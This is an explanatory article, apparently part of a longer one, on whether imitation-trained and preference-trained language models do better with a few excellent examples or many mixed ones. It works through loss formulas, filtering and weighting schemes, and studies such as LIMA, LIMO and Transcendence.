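# Quality versus quantity of examples in imitation learning and preference modelling

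## Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning system on recorded examples of the behaviour that someone wants from it. These examples, called demonstrations, can be written answers, games of Go or the paths of a robot arm. Training adjusts the system until it gives high probability to the actions or words in the demonstrations. In robotics and game playing, this method is usually called behaviour cloning. Demonstrations vary in quality, and excellent ones are usually scarcer than middling ones, so anyone who assembles a training set has to choose between a small set of the best examples and a larger set that includes weaker ones. Preference modelling instead learns from comparisons, each made up of two examples and a label for the better one, so a weak example is clearly useful as the worse of the two.

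A developer has a thousand summaries, ten for each of a hundred articles. A few are excellent, most are passable and some are poor. To get a model that writes excellent summaries, the developer could train it on the best summary of each article and discard the other nine hundred. The developer could also train it on all thousand, but then most of what the model copies would be mediocre. A third option is to ask people to pick the better summary in each of many pairs, and train on their choices.

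*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. Hired workers scored summaries from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), with 4 meaning okay but with a lot of room for improvement. One post came from a young woman with two jobs who had no shifts that week because she had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job. Her own summary scored 6. A summary by a model trained through imitation got the week wrong and scored 3, and the post's title on its own scored 2. The human-written summaries in the evaluation earned a 7 only 23% of the time. If that share holds for the whole dataset, keeping only the summaries that would score 7 would leave about 28,000 demonstrations and discard about 95,000.

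### How imitation training works

For language, imitation training normally starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how such a model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a few facts about the calendar. It produced the right name but continued the text as a web page might. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and supervised fine-tuning is fine-tuning by imitation. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and other training after the base stage, responded to the same words with two sentences giving the president's name and the dates of his terms.

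A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its trainers want, and training consists of small adjustments that reduce it. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the request and the words before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the loss in that form:

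`imitation loss = −log p(word 1) − log p(word 2, given word 1) − …`

Suppose the demonstrated summary is just "Forgot schedule". The model gives "Forgot" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, then "schedule" a probability of 0.2 as the second. The probability of the whole demonstration is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and with natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. Training raises both probabilities. If they reach 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51 + 0.92 = 1.43. It would be zero only if the model gave each word a probability of 1.

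This formula has no term for quality. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. They add that it rewards a model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones.

A small calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose eight out of ten people write the same mediocre summary of an article, the other two write the same excellent one, and the model divides all its probability between these two texts. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives the excellent summary a probability of 0.2, its share of the demonstrations. A model that wrote the excellent summary nine times out of ten would have an average loss of 1.86. Readers would prefer that second model, but imitation training on these demonstrations would push it back towards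 the mediocre summary.

### How a preference model works

A preference model takes a request and a response and gives the response a single number, its score. Many papers call it a reward model. Its training data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request with a mark on the better one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used the following loss for each pair:

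`pair loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))`

Here `r_good` is the score of the better response and `r_bad` is the score of the worse one. The formula depends only on the difference between them.

| Score gap (better minus worse) | Implied probability that the better response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

At a gap of 0, the model scores both items in the pair equally and the loss is log 2. At a gap of 2, the model orders the pair correctly by a comfortable margin, so there is little left to correct. At −2, it orders the pair incorrectly, and the loss is about seventeen times as large as at 2. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model orders incorrectly or scores almost equally.

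The middle column of the table comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The model assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives the pair loss as the negative log-probability of the observed preference under this model. The two methods therefore use the same kind of loss, which imitation applies to a text and preference modelling applies to a verdict about two texts.

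Because only the difference between the two scores matters, adding 100 to both changes nothing. Zhao concludes that a score doesn't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. A preference model trained only on pairs of poor summaries could learn to pick the better of the two, but nothing in its data would show that better summaries exist. The method's advantage is that comparisons are often easier to get than demonstrations. Zhao notes that a rater who could not write the ideal answer can often still say which of two answers is safer or more helpful.

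A preference model only scores text, so using it to improve a system's output takes a further step. Stiennon and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they sampled many summaries from an imitation-trained model and kept the one with the highest score. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to make the writing model more likely to produce high-scoring summaries.

### Putting both methods to the same test

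An imitation-trained model produces text and a preference model produces scores, so it is hard to compare directly how much each has learned. The usual solution is to rank responses with the imitation-trained model too, by treating the more probable of two responses as the one it prefers. Both models' rankings can then be compared with human judgements on the same pairs of responses.

Length complicates the ranking, because each extra word multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. The two-word summary above had log-probabilities of −0.69 and −1.61, which sum to −2.30 and average −1.15. A four-word summary in which each word has probability 0.4 sums to −3.67 but averages −0.92, so it ranks lower by sum and higher by average. Askell and colleagues used the sum for training, as is normal, and the average for ranking, which helped significantly when responses differed in length. They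 also computed the imitation loss over only the words of the response, not the request, which also improved the results. Without these choices, the imitation baseline would have been weaker and preference modelling would have looked better than it is.

Stiennon and colleagues tested log-probability as a guide to summary quality by measuring how often it matched their human labelers' choices between two summaries, where guessing would match 50% of the time. On pairs from a small imitation-trained model, the log-probabilities of a larger imitation-trained model matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time, and a preference model of that larger size matched them 71% of the time. On pairs from a model already improved with human feedback, the figures were 47% and 62%. Log-probability was therefore almost unrelated to quality among the better summaries. Length seems to be part of the reason,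 as the log-probabilities were higher for the shorter summary in roughly seven pairs out of ten.

The ranking test favours the preference model, which is trained only to order pairs. It also measures whether a model can recognise a good response, which is related to but different from being able to write one. A model trained on good enough demonstrations could rank poorly and still write well.

### Binary and ranked quality

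Askell and colleagues divided their tasks into binary ones, where a response is either right or wrong, and ranked ones, where quality comes in many degrees. Their main example of a binary task is writing a Python function, which either passes its tests or fails them. Summarizing an article is a ranked task, because one of two summaries will usually be better even though no summary is the correct one.

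The boundary between binary and ranked tasks depends on what is measured. Askell and colleagues note that passing a test is binary while the quality of code looks more like a continuum, since two functions can both pass and one can still be clearer or faster. They classified HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as ranked because the answer marked correct is only the most sensible of those offered. It could reasonably have been classified as binary, since each question has one answer marked correct.

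The distinction matters when developers build demonstrations from pairs. Askell and colleagues trained their imitation models on the better response in each pair. With binary quality, the better response is always right, and a developer can discard the wrong one without choosing a quality threshold. With ranked quality, the better response may still be weak. A summary that deserves a 3 becomes a demonstration whenever its partner deserves a 2. If the pairs are random, both summaries come from the worse half of the collection a quarter of the time. Removing these weak demonstrations requires a cut-off on the scale, and raising the cut-off leaves fewer examples.

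### The sentence that states the choice

Askell and colleagues described the trade-off between quality and quantity when they compared preference models with imitation-trained models. They found that preference models ranked responses much better on tasks where quality was ranked, and about equally well where it was binary. They called this result quite intuitive in some respects, because a developer who uses imitation for a task with ranked quality must either "only train on the very best data", which limits the size of the dataset, or train the model to imitate "a lot of examples of lower quality".

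The sentence explains a result, but the accompanying experiments did not test that explanation. On the summarisation data, the researchers trained their imitation models on the winners of some 64,000 pairs, whatever the absolute quality of those winners. They did not compare these models with one trained on a small selection of the best summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had left a similar gap a year earlier. They wrote that a fair comparison would have meant spending as much labeler time on writing high-quality demonstrations as they had spent on collecting comparisons, and they left it out as prohibitively expensive. The early evidence therefore favours comparisons over imitating a mixed collection of examples, but leaves open how well a model would have done by imitating only the best ones.

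*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) later quotes the sentence outside the context of chat assistants, as a description of a trade-off between the quality and the availability of data. The paper discusses AI agents that act on a user's behalf and might learn the user's attitude to risk by copying the user's past choices.

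## The argument for training on only the best examples

Of the two options that Askell and colleagues described, training on only the very best data has become the usual one. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call imitation of curated or filtered data the predominant way of fine-tuning language models. Filtering means keeping the examples that pass a quality test and discarding the rest, and the kept fraction is the share that survives. The case for a very small kept fraction rests on five premises:

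1. An imitator does about as well as its examples do on average.
2. A few examples are enough.
3. A developer can identify the best examples.
4. The best examples cover the situations that the system will meet.
5. The discarded examples have nothing to teach.

The premise about averages supplies the reason to filter, since better examples on average should produce a better imitator. The other premises are that filtering is possible and has no downside. The developer with a thousand summaries of a hundred articles raises the average quality by keeping only the best summary of each article. But the plan works only if a hundred summaries are enough to learn from, the developer's ratings picked out the best ones, the hundred articles resemble the ones users will send, and the other nine hundred summaries contain nothing useful. Each of these conditions could be partly true, so in practice developers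 mostly have to decide how much to filter.

### The average as a ceiling

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a short proof of the premise about averages for the simplest case, in which several experts face the same range of situations and each supplies an equal share of the answers. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model's probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. If three chess players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, a model that copies all three, and picks moves in proportion to its probabilities, finds it in 40%. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model can't beat the best player. Training on the best player alone would give 50%, and this ten-point gain is the benefit claimed for filtering.

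Agents that learn Atari games by imitation reach such a ceiling when they have enough data. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) studied eight games, including Breakout and Space Invaders. For each game they trained an expert agent by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion samples of its play, and then trained imitators with between a thousand and five million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). As the researchers used more computation for training, the imitators' average scores rose along a smooth curve that levelled off at the expert's average. The largest imitators reached that average in every game except Space Invaders. The researchers expect this ceiling to rise or fall with the expert's skill.

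Each of these datasets came from a single expert, so the average covers one player's better and worse games. The experiment supports the premise but does not test it on a mixture of strong and weak players.

The same researchers also found an imitator that scored far below the average of its examples. They collected about 55 billion samples of play from AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules to play NetHack, a dungeon game that hides much of the relevant information from the player. With one type of character, the best imitator scored 7,784 points, while the games in the dataset averaged 17,274. This may be partly because AutoAscend keeps track of events from long ago. The imitation loss kept falling noticeably until the imitator could look back over about 4,096 steps, and it fell further when the imitator could also see the character's inventory, which earlier work had usually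 left out. So it is safer to treat the average of the examples as roughly the best result to expect from an ordinary imitator, which may do a good deal worse.

### Drivers who disagree

A model that imitates a mixture of people can perform worse than a model that imitates any one of them. Suppose that half the drivers in a dataset safely pass an obstacle on the left and half safely pass it on the right. If the model outputs a single steering angle and training minimises the squared error, the angle with the lowest average error is halfway between the two groups' angles, and the car drives into the obstacle.

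A model that outputs probabilities can represent both choices, but it can also keep switching between them. If it picks a side afresh at every moment, with equal odds, and must pick the same side five times in a row before the car is clearly committed to one route, the chance of five matching picks is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers a single decision by a model that can represent any set of probabilities, while in driving each decision has to fit the ones before it.

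Filtering by quality might not help. The safest tenth of drivers could contain as many who go left as who go right, and a model trained on their data would crash as often as one trained on everyone's. Data from one ordinary driver would work better because that driver is consistent. For tasks like this, a developer needs examples that agree with each other, which a quality score does not measure.

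### How a copy can beat its sources

The proof about averages also assumes that the model picks its answers in proportion to its probabilities. A setting called temperature changes this by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.25, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. Near 0, the system almost always picks the most probable answer.

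When a model learns from many sources, sampling from it at a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. For example, a large group of chess players might each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six worse moves, playing each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that copies them perfectly also plays the best move 40% of the time. Near 0, it plays the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature copy can also beat a single expert whose mistakes are random, because the correct answer is still that expert's most common one.

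To test this, they used games from Lichess, a free chess website that published about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained several models of about 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models received no ratings, no rules and no picture of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300 and a third from those up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

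At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, well above any player in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weaker players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

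The model capped at 1,500 did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. They found that moves in frequently occurring positions became less varied as the rating cap rose. But they compared only three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most middle-game positions because those are unique.

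*CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that can follow instructions about playing style. In a tournament, its base version played 200 games against the Transcendence model capped at 1,500, winning 163, drawing 30 and losing 7, a gap of about 363 rating points. It beat Chess-GPT, an earlier model with the same number of parameters and the same kind of training text, by only 166 points. *CHSM8* predicted that the Transcendence model would do badly because of the cap on its training games. The voting effect can make a copy better than weak players, but these results suggest that copying stronger players improves it more.

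### Why shared errors do not cancel

Voting works only when players make different mistakes. Suppose that 60% of players fall for the same tempting capture and 40% find the right move. A model trained to imitate them is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but never right near 0, where it always plays the capture. Adding more players of the same kind doesn't help, because they make the same mistake equally often.

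In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that non-experts often have the same misconceptions. To study when a model can outperform its sources, they used invented facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. When each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, a small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

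They also describe a way for a model to beat its sources that doesn't rely on errors cancelling, provided people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training answers in their own field, a model that simply copies the data at a temperature of 1 gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% right in both fields, and so beats both experts. The proof about averages doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. In the experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

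In a harder test, no expert knew the answers, because each question combined two facts from different experts' areas. A larger model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

All these experts were simulated, but real chess data offer some support for the idea that it matters which expert produced each example. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) started from one chess model and made ten versions, each fine-tuned on the games of a single grandmaster. Another component learned which versions to rely on in a given position. The combination did better than a simple average of the ten models' parameters, and better than the same design with the games shuffled at random between the ten versions. The second result suggests that the gain came from keeping each player's games together.

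The premise about averages is therefore a reasonable default when a model simply copies one kind of source. It underestimates what a model can get from many sources whose errors differ or whose knowledge is complementary, and strict filtering could do harm in these cases. A developer who ranked the lawyer and the cryptographer by overall accuracy would find them tied, and would lose 18 points by keeping only one.

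### The trade-off in numbers

*Mixture of Masters* also found that the weakest of its ten single-player models had the smallest training sets. All ten were trained on grandmaster games, so high quality did not make up for a shortage of examples.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe a "quantity-quality dilemma" in *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*. They took all the runs, from early failures to the best, of an agent learning to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, and trained separate imitators on the top 10%, 25% and 50% of the runs and on all of them. All four imitators were mediocre. The larger sets contained too much poor walking, while the smaller ones led to compounding errors, where a slight mistake puts the robot in a position that none of the examples cover and it then makes a bigger mistake.

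Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far an imitator's behaviour can stray from that of its demonstrator. Part of this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. That suggests a simple formula for the trade-off:

`result = mean quality of the kept examples − c / √(number kept)`

The constant c stands for how much the model has to learn from the examples. Suppose the quality of 100,000 examples follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and is measured in standard deviations above the average.

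| Examples kept | Mean quality | Result if c = 10 | Result if c = 100 | Result if c = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (1,000) | 2.67 | **2.35** | −0.50 | −6.82 |
| Top 10% (10,000) | 1.75 | 1.65 | **0.75** | −1.25 |
| Top half (50,000) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | **−0.54** |
| All (100,000) | 0 | −0.03 | −0.32 | −0.95 |

When there is little to learn (a low c), training on the top 1%, a thousand examples, gives by far the best result. At c = 100, those thousand examples give a worse result than the full dataset, and the top 10% is best. At c = 300, the top half is best, but its result is still below the average quality of the original examples, much like what happened with Liu and colleagues' robot. Using all the data is the best of the four options only when c is above about 610.

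The best choice also depends on the size of the pool and how much the examples vary in quality. With ten million examples, each option keeps a hundred times as many, so every square root is ten times larger. A task with c = 100 then gives the results in the c = 10 column, and the top 1% becomes the best choice. A team with a huge pool can therefore filter much more strictly than a team with a small one, even for the same task. If the examples differ only half as much in quality, filtering gains half as much, and the best choice is the one that would otherwise apply at twice the value of c.

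One factor that makes c small is how close the model already is to the behaviour it should copy. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, and saved copies of it at different stages. They then trained these copies to imitate the finished agent, using between 1 and 1,024 recorded runs. A copy saved two thirds of the way through training did well with any number of runs, while an untrained agent needed a large number. This is a reason to expect a capable base model to need fewer demonstrations than a robot that starts from nothing.

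The formula overstates the case for strict filtering because it counts examples without accounting for their variety, assumes that the quality scores contain no errors, and gives the discarded examples no value. If the scores are unreliable, the top 1% will be worse than the table implies.

### Filtering as a choice of weights

Filtering examples is a way of weighting them. If training multiplies each example's imitation loss by a weight before adding the losses together, filtering gives the kept examples a weight of 1 and the discarded ones a weight of 0. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe ordinary fine-tuning this way in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They point out that there may be few good examples on difficult problems, and that discarding the rest wastes the computation used to generate them.

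Qin and Springenberg show why weights of 0 and 1 work as well as they do. Give an example a reward of 1 if it passes the quality test and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the model's success rate, meaning how often its own outputs would pass. The available examples come from some other source, such as a person or an earlier model, so the calculation has to correct for the difference. It multiplies each example's reward by the model's probability for that example divided by the source's probability, and averages the results. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Replacing the ratio of probabilities with its logarithm therefore gives a quantity that can't be larger than the success rate:

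`success rate ≥ constant + average of (reward × log p(example))`

Examples with a reward of 0 drop out of the average, so the model learns to imitate only the filtered set. Lowering the loss on that set raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound is tight when the model matches the source of the examples and loosens as the model moves away from it, which leaves room for improvement.

The smallest example has two levers. Pulling the left one succeeds half the time, and pulling the right one always succeeds. The source pulls each equally often, and the developer keeps only the successful pulls. Two thirds of these are pulls of the right lever and one third are lucky pulls of the left. The imitator copies these proportions and succeeds about 83% of the time. This is better than the source's 75% but worse than the 100% success rate of the training examples, because the filter kept the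 lucky pulls of the worse lever.

One of the improvements that Qin and Springenberg propose is to use more than one quality threshold. The weight of an example is then the number of thresholds that it passes. With summaries scored from 1 to 7 and thresholds just above 4, 5 and 6, a summary that scored 7 has a weight of 3, one that scored 6 has a weight of 2, one that scored 5 has a weight of 1, and the rest have 0. They tried this on recordings of simulated robots that included both good and bad runs:

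| Robot | All runs | Top 10% | All runs first, then top 10% | The same, with graded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 39.3 |
| Hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 84.9 |
| Walker | 26.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 66.2 |

For the hopper and the walker, most of the benefit came from discarding the worst 90%, which is good evidence for filtering when runs vary this much. Grading the remaining 10% added another four to seven points. The paper claims that graded weights beat every simpler form of imitation on all tasks, but in its half-cheetah results, plain training on the top 10% scored slightly higher. Grading made almost no difference on recordings of expert runs.

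Filtering had the opposite effect in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to handle several objects in order. One dataset contained only successful runs. An imitator trained on all of them scored 62.5, while one trained on the top 5% scored 28.9. Filtering presumably added little quality because every run had succeeded, and it removed most of the data. Starting from a model trained on other, partly successful runs raised the score for the top 5% to 45.6, and graded weights raised it to 58.2.

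Graded weights also reduce the effective quantity of data. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of examples, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A thousand examples with equal weights count as a thousand, but if a hundred of them have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the effective number is about 331. With this measure, graded weights can be put into the trade-off formula. In the c = 100 case, the best weights are 0 for examples less than 0.87 standard deviations above the average and rise linearly with quality beyond that point. That keeps the top 19% of the examples, with an effective number of about 11,300 and a weighted mean quality of 1.81. The result is 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the top 10% with equal weights. The best plan in this illustration still discards four examples out of five, but it uses nearly twice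 as many as simple filtering would.

Qin and Springenberg's second improvement weights each kept example by the model's current probability for it divided by the source's probability. In the lever example, this makes successful pulls of the right-hand lever count for more and more until the model always chooses that lever. They used the method to fine-tune a language model with 32 billion parameters on a thousand carefully selected solutions to difficult problems. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems.

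Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method of *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), uses the model's probability as a weight without dividing by the source's. If the source had pulled the left lever nine times out of ten, 1,000 pulls would produce 450 successes on the left and 100 on the right. Weights based on the model's probability alone would push the model towards the left lever, because it is the more common choice among the successes. Dividing by the source's probability corrects for this.

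Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning can help a great deal or do harm. With 10,000 training examples, it raised the average score on five mathematics tests to 27.8%, from 16.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On three medical tests, which used a different base model, it averaged 29.2%, below both ordinary fine-tuning (33.4%) and the base model without fine-tuning (31.4%). They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which examples that the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which makes them more probable still, and the effective number of examples shrinks. When they added a penalty for moving away from the base model, the medical average rose to 42.0% and the mathematics average to 28.8%.

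Researchers have not settled which examples should count for more. *Success Can Still Fail* (November 2026) compares equal weighting with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, each with and without a penalty, in models that train repeatedly on their own successful outputs. It also describes ForTIFAI, a method for preventing models from getting worse under repeated training. ForTIFAI reduces the influence of words the model already predicts with confidence, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning reduces the influence of words the model finds improbable.

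## Are a few examples enough?

Strict filtering leaves few examples, so it works best with a model that already has most of the ability they demonstrate (a low c in the trade-off formula). *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Meta researchers, presented the best-known evidence that a thousand examples can be enough to train a chat assistant.

### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

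Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests and responses. They used ordinary imitation, with no preference model and no reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves.

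The training set in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" was meant to have varied requests but responses in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, it included only top answers with a score of at least 10. It excluded answers that had fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with five other systems on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with the fifth system, Alpaca 65B, provides the most direct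 evidence about quantity because both models started from the same base model. Alpaca learned from 52,000 automatically generated examples, yet the workers tended to prefer LIMA.

Alpaca's examples differed from LIMA's in quality and style as well as number, so Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller tests that varied one property at a time. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and asked GPT-3.5 to grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering raised the average grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange answers also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, which are well written but all respond to "how to" requests. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

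The filter removed answers in the wrong style as well as poor ones, so some of the half-point difference may come from consistent style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two websites also differ in more than the variety of their requests. The result on quantity is the most surprising, but it covers only extra examples from the same source that had passed the same filter, so it doesn't show that a larger and more varied collection would have been useless.

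A small dataset can also be used for a long training run. The researchers trained the model on the 1,000 examples 15 times, and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by looking at its responses to 50 other requests. They chose by hand because the usual measure was misleading. As training continued, the model's predictions of unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while its own responses got better.

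The thousand examples also covered some situations poorly. None contained more than one exchange, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 longer dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Only 13 of the original examples showed how to handle a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to just 6 of 10 test requests with malicious intent.

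*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online forum post, objects that LIMA's evaluation was unusually thin, with no benchmark tests. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues question whether the careful selection of examples mattered. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and found that these consistently worked better than LIMA's manual selection when GPT-4 and another language model judged the results. The judges may have been biased towards longer responses. Even so, the result suggests that a thousand examples can be very effective even if they aren't the ones a careful human editor would pick.

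### What the model already knows

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the stage that produces the base model. On this view, later training mainly teaches the model which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples can be enough because they don't have to teach the model any facts or skills.

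Words such as "knowledge" and "abilities" make the hypothesis hard to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task using a given model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model, very short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

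No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones of three types. Some programs contain a prompt with instructions or worked examples. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. Prompts and training examples are stored in compressed form, using the model's own predictions:

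`bits needed for a text = −log₂ p(text)`

The summary "Forgot schedule", which has a probability of 0.1, would take about 3.3 bits to encode. This is the imitation loss in a different unit. The less probable a text is under the model, the more bits it takes.

One of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of plain English) raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of the program was probably code, since the script alone takes about 2,800 to 3,700 bits in programs that rely on prompts or training examples.

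So little information can't teach a model arithmetic, so this result is strong evidence that OLMo3-32B could already solve most of these problems and needed only a small change to do so. It is weaker evidence about how many examples a developer has to collect, because the 4,358 bits don't include the work of finding the program. The researchers tried many settings and had 395,000 training examples to draw on.

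Higher scores also took much more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an image file, to get OLMo3-32B to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. With SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the score levelled off only at around 6 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. Lambert and others had argued against the hypothesis, noting that models keep improving with more fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because a few hundred bytes can bring out most of an ability while the last few points require far more.

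### Fewer than a thousand examples for mathematics

Grade-school problems are easy for current models, and teaching style is a modest goal. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LIMO* that a few examples are also enough for competition mathematics. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. Of the rest, they kept problems that even strong models often failed to solve, then sampled for variety. This left 817 problems, fewer than one in ten thousand of the original set.

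For each problem they collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and selected those that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and checked their own results. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 817 solutions, and compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on two much larger datasets:

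| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | **57.1%** | **94.8%** |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

Training on a hundred thousand examples from NuminaMath made the model worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the uneven quality of the solutions.

The starting model matters at least as much as the examples. When the researchers trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 solutions, it scored 10.0% on the AIME. The newer model differed mainly in having better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. Both models had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they had learned from more than the 817 examples.

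Ye and colleagues ran two further tests with 500 problems each. In the first, they varied only the solutions, which they had graded on five levels. A model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on the worst. In the second, they varied the problems and had DeepSeek-R1 write all the solutions. A model trained on problems from past AIME exams scored 51.5% on the 2024 exam, 16 points higher than one trained on easy problems.

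The 500 AIME problems behind that 51.5% were a random sample, yet they produced most of the improvement that the 817 carefully chosen ones did. They may have had an advantage because they came from the same competition as the test, but it seems that a developer who knows where to find suitable problems can skip much of the filtering.

A separate project called s1, by Muennighoff and colleagues, came to a similar conclusion in 2025 with 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000.

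### Improvement up to half a million examples

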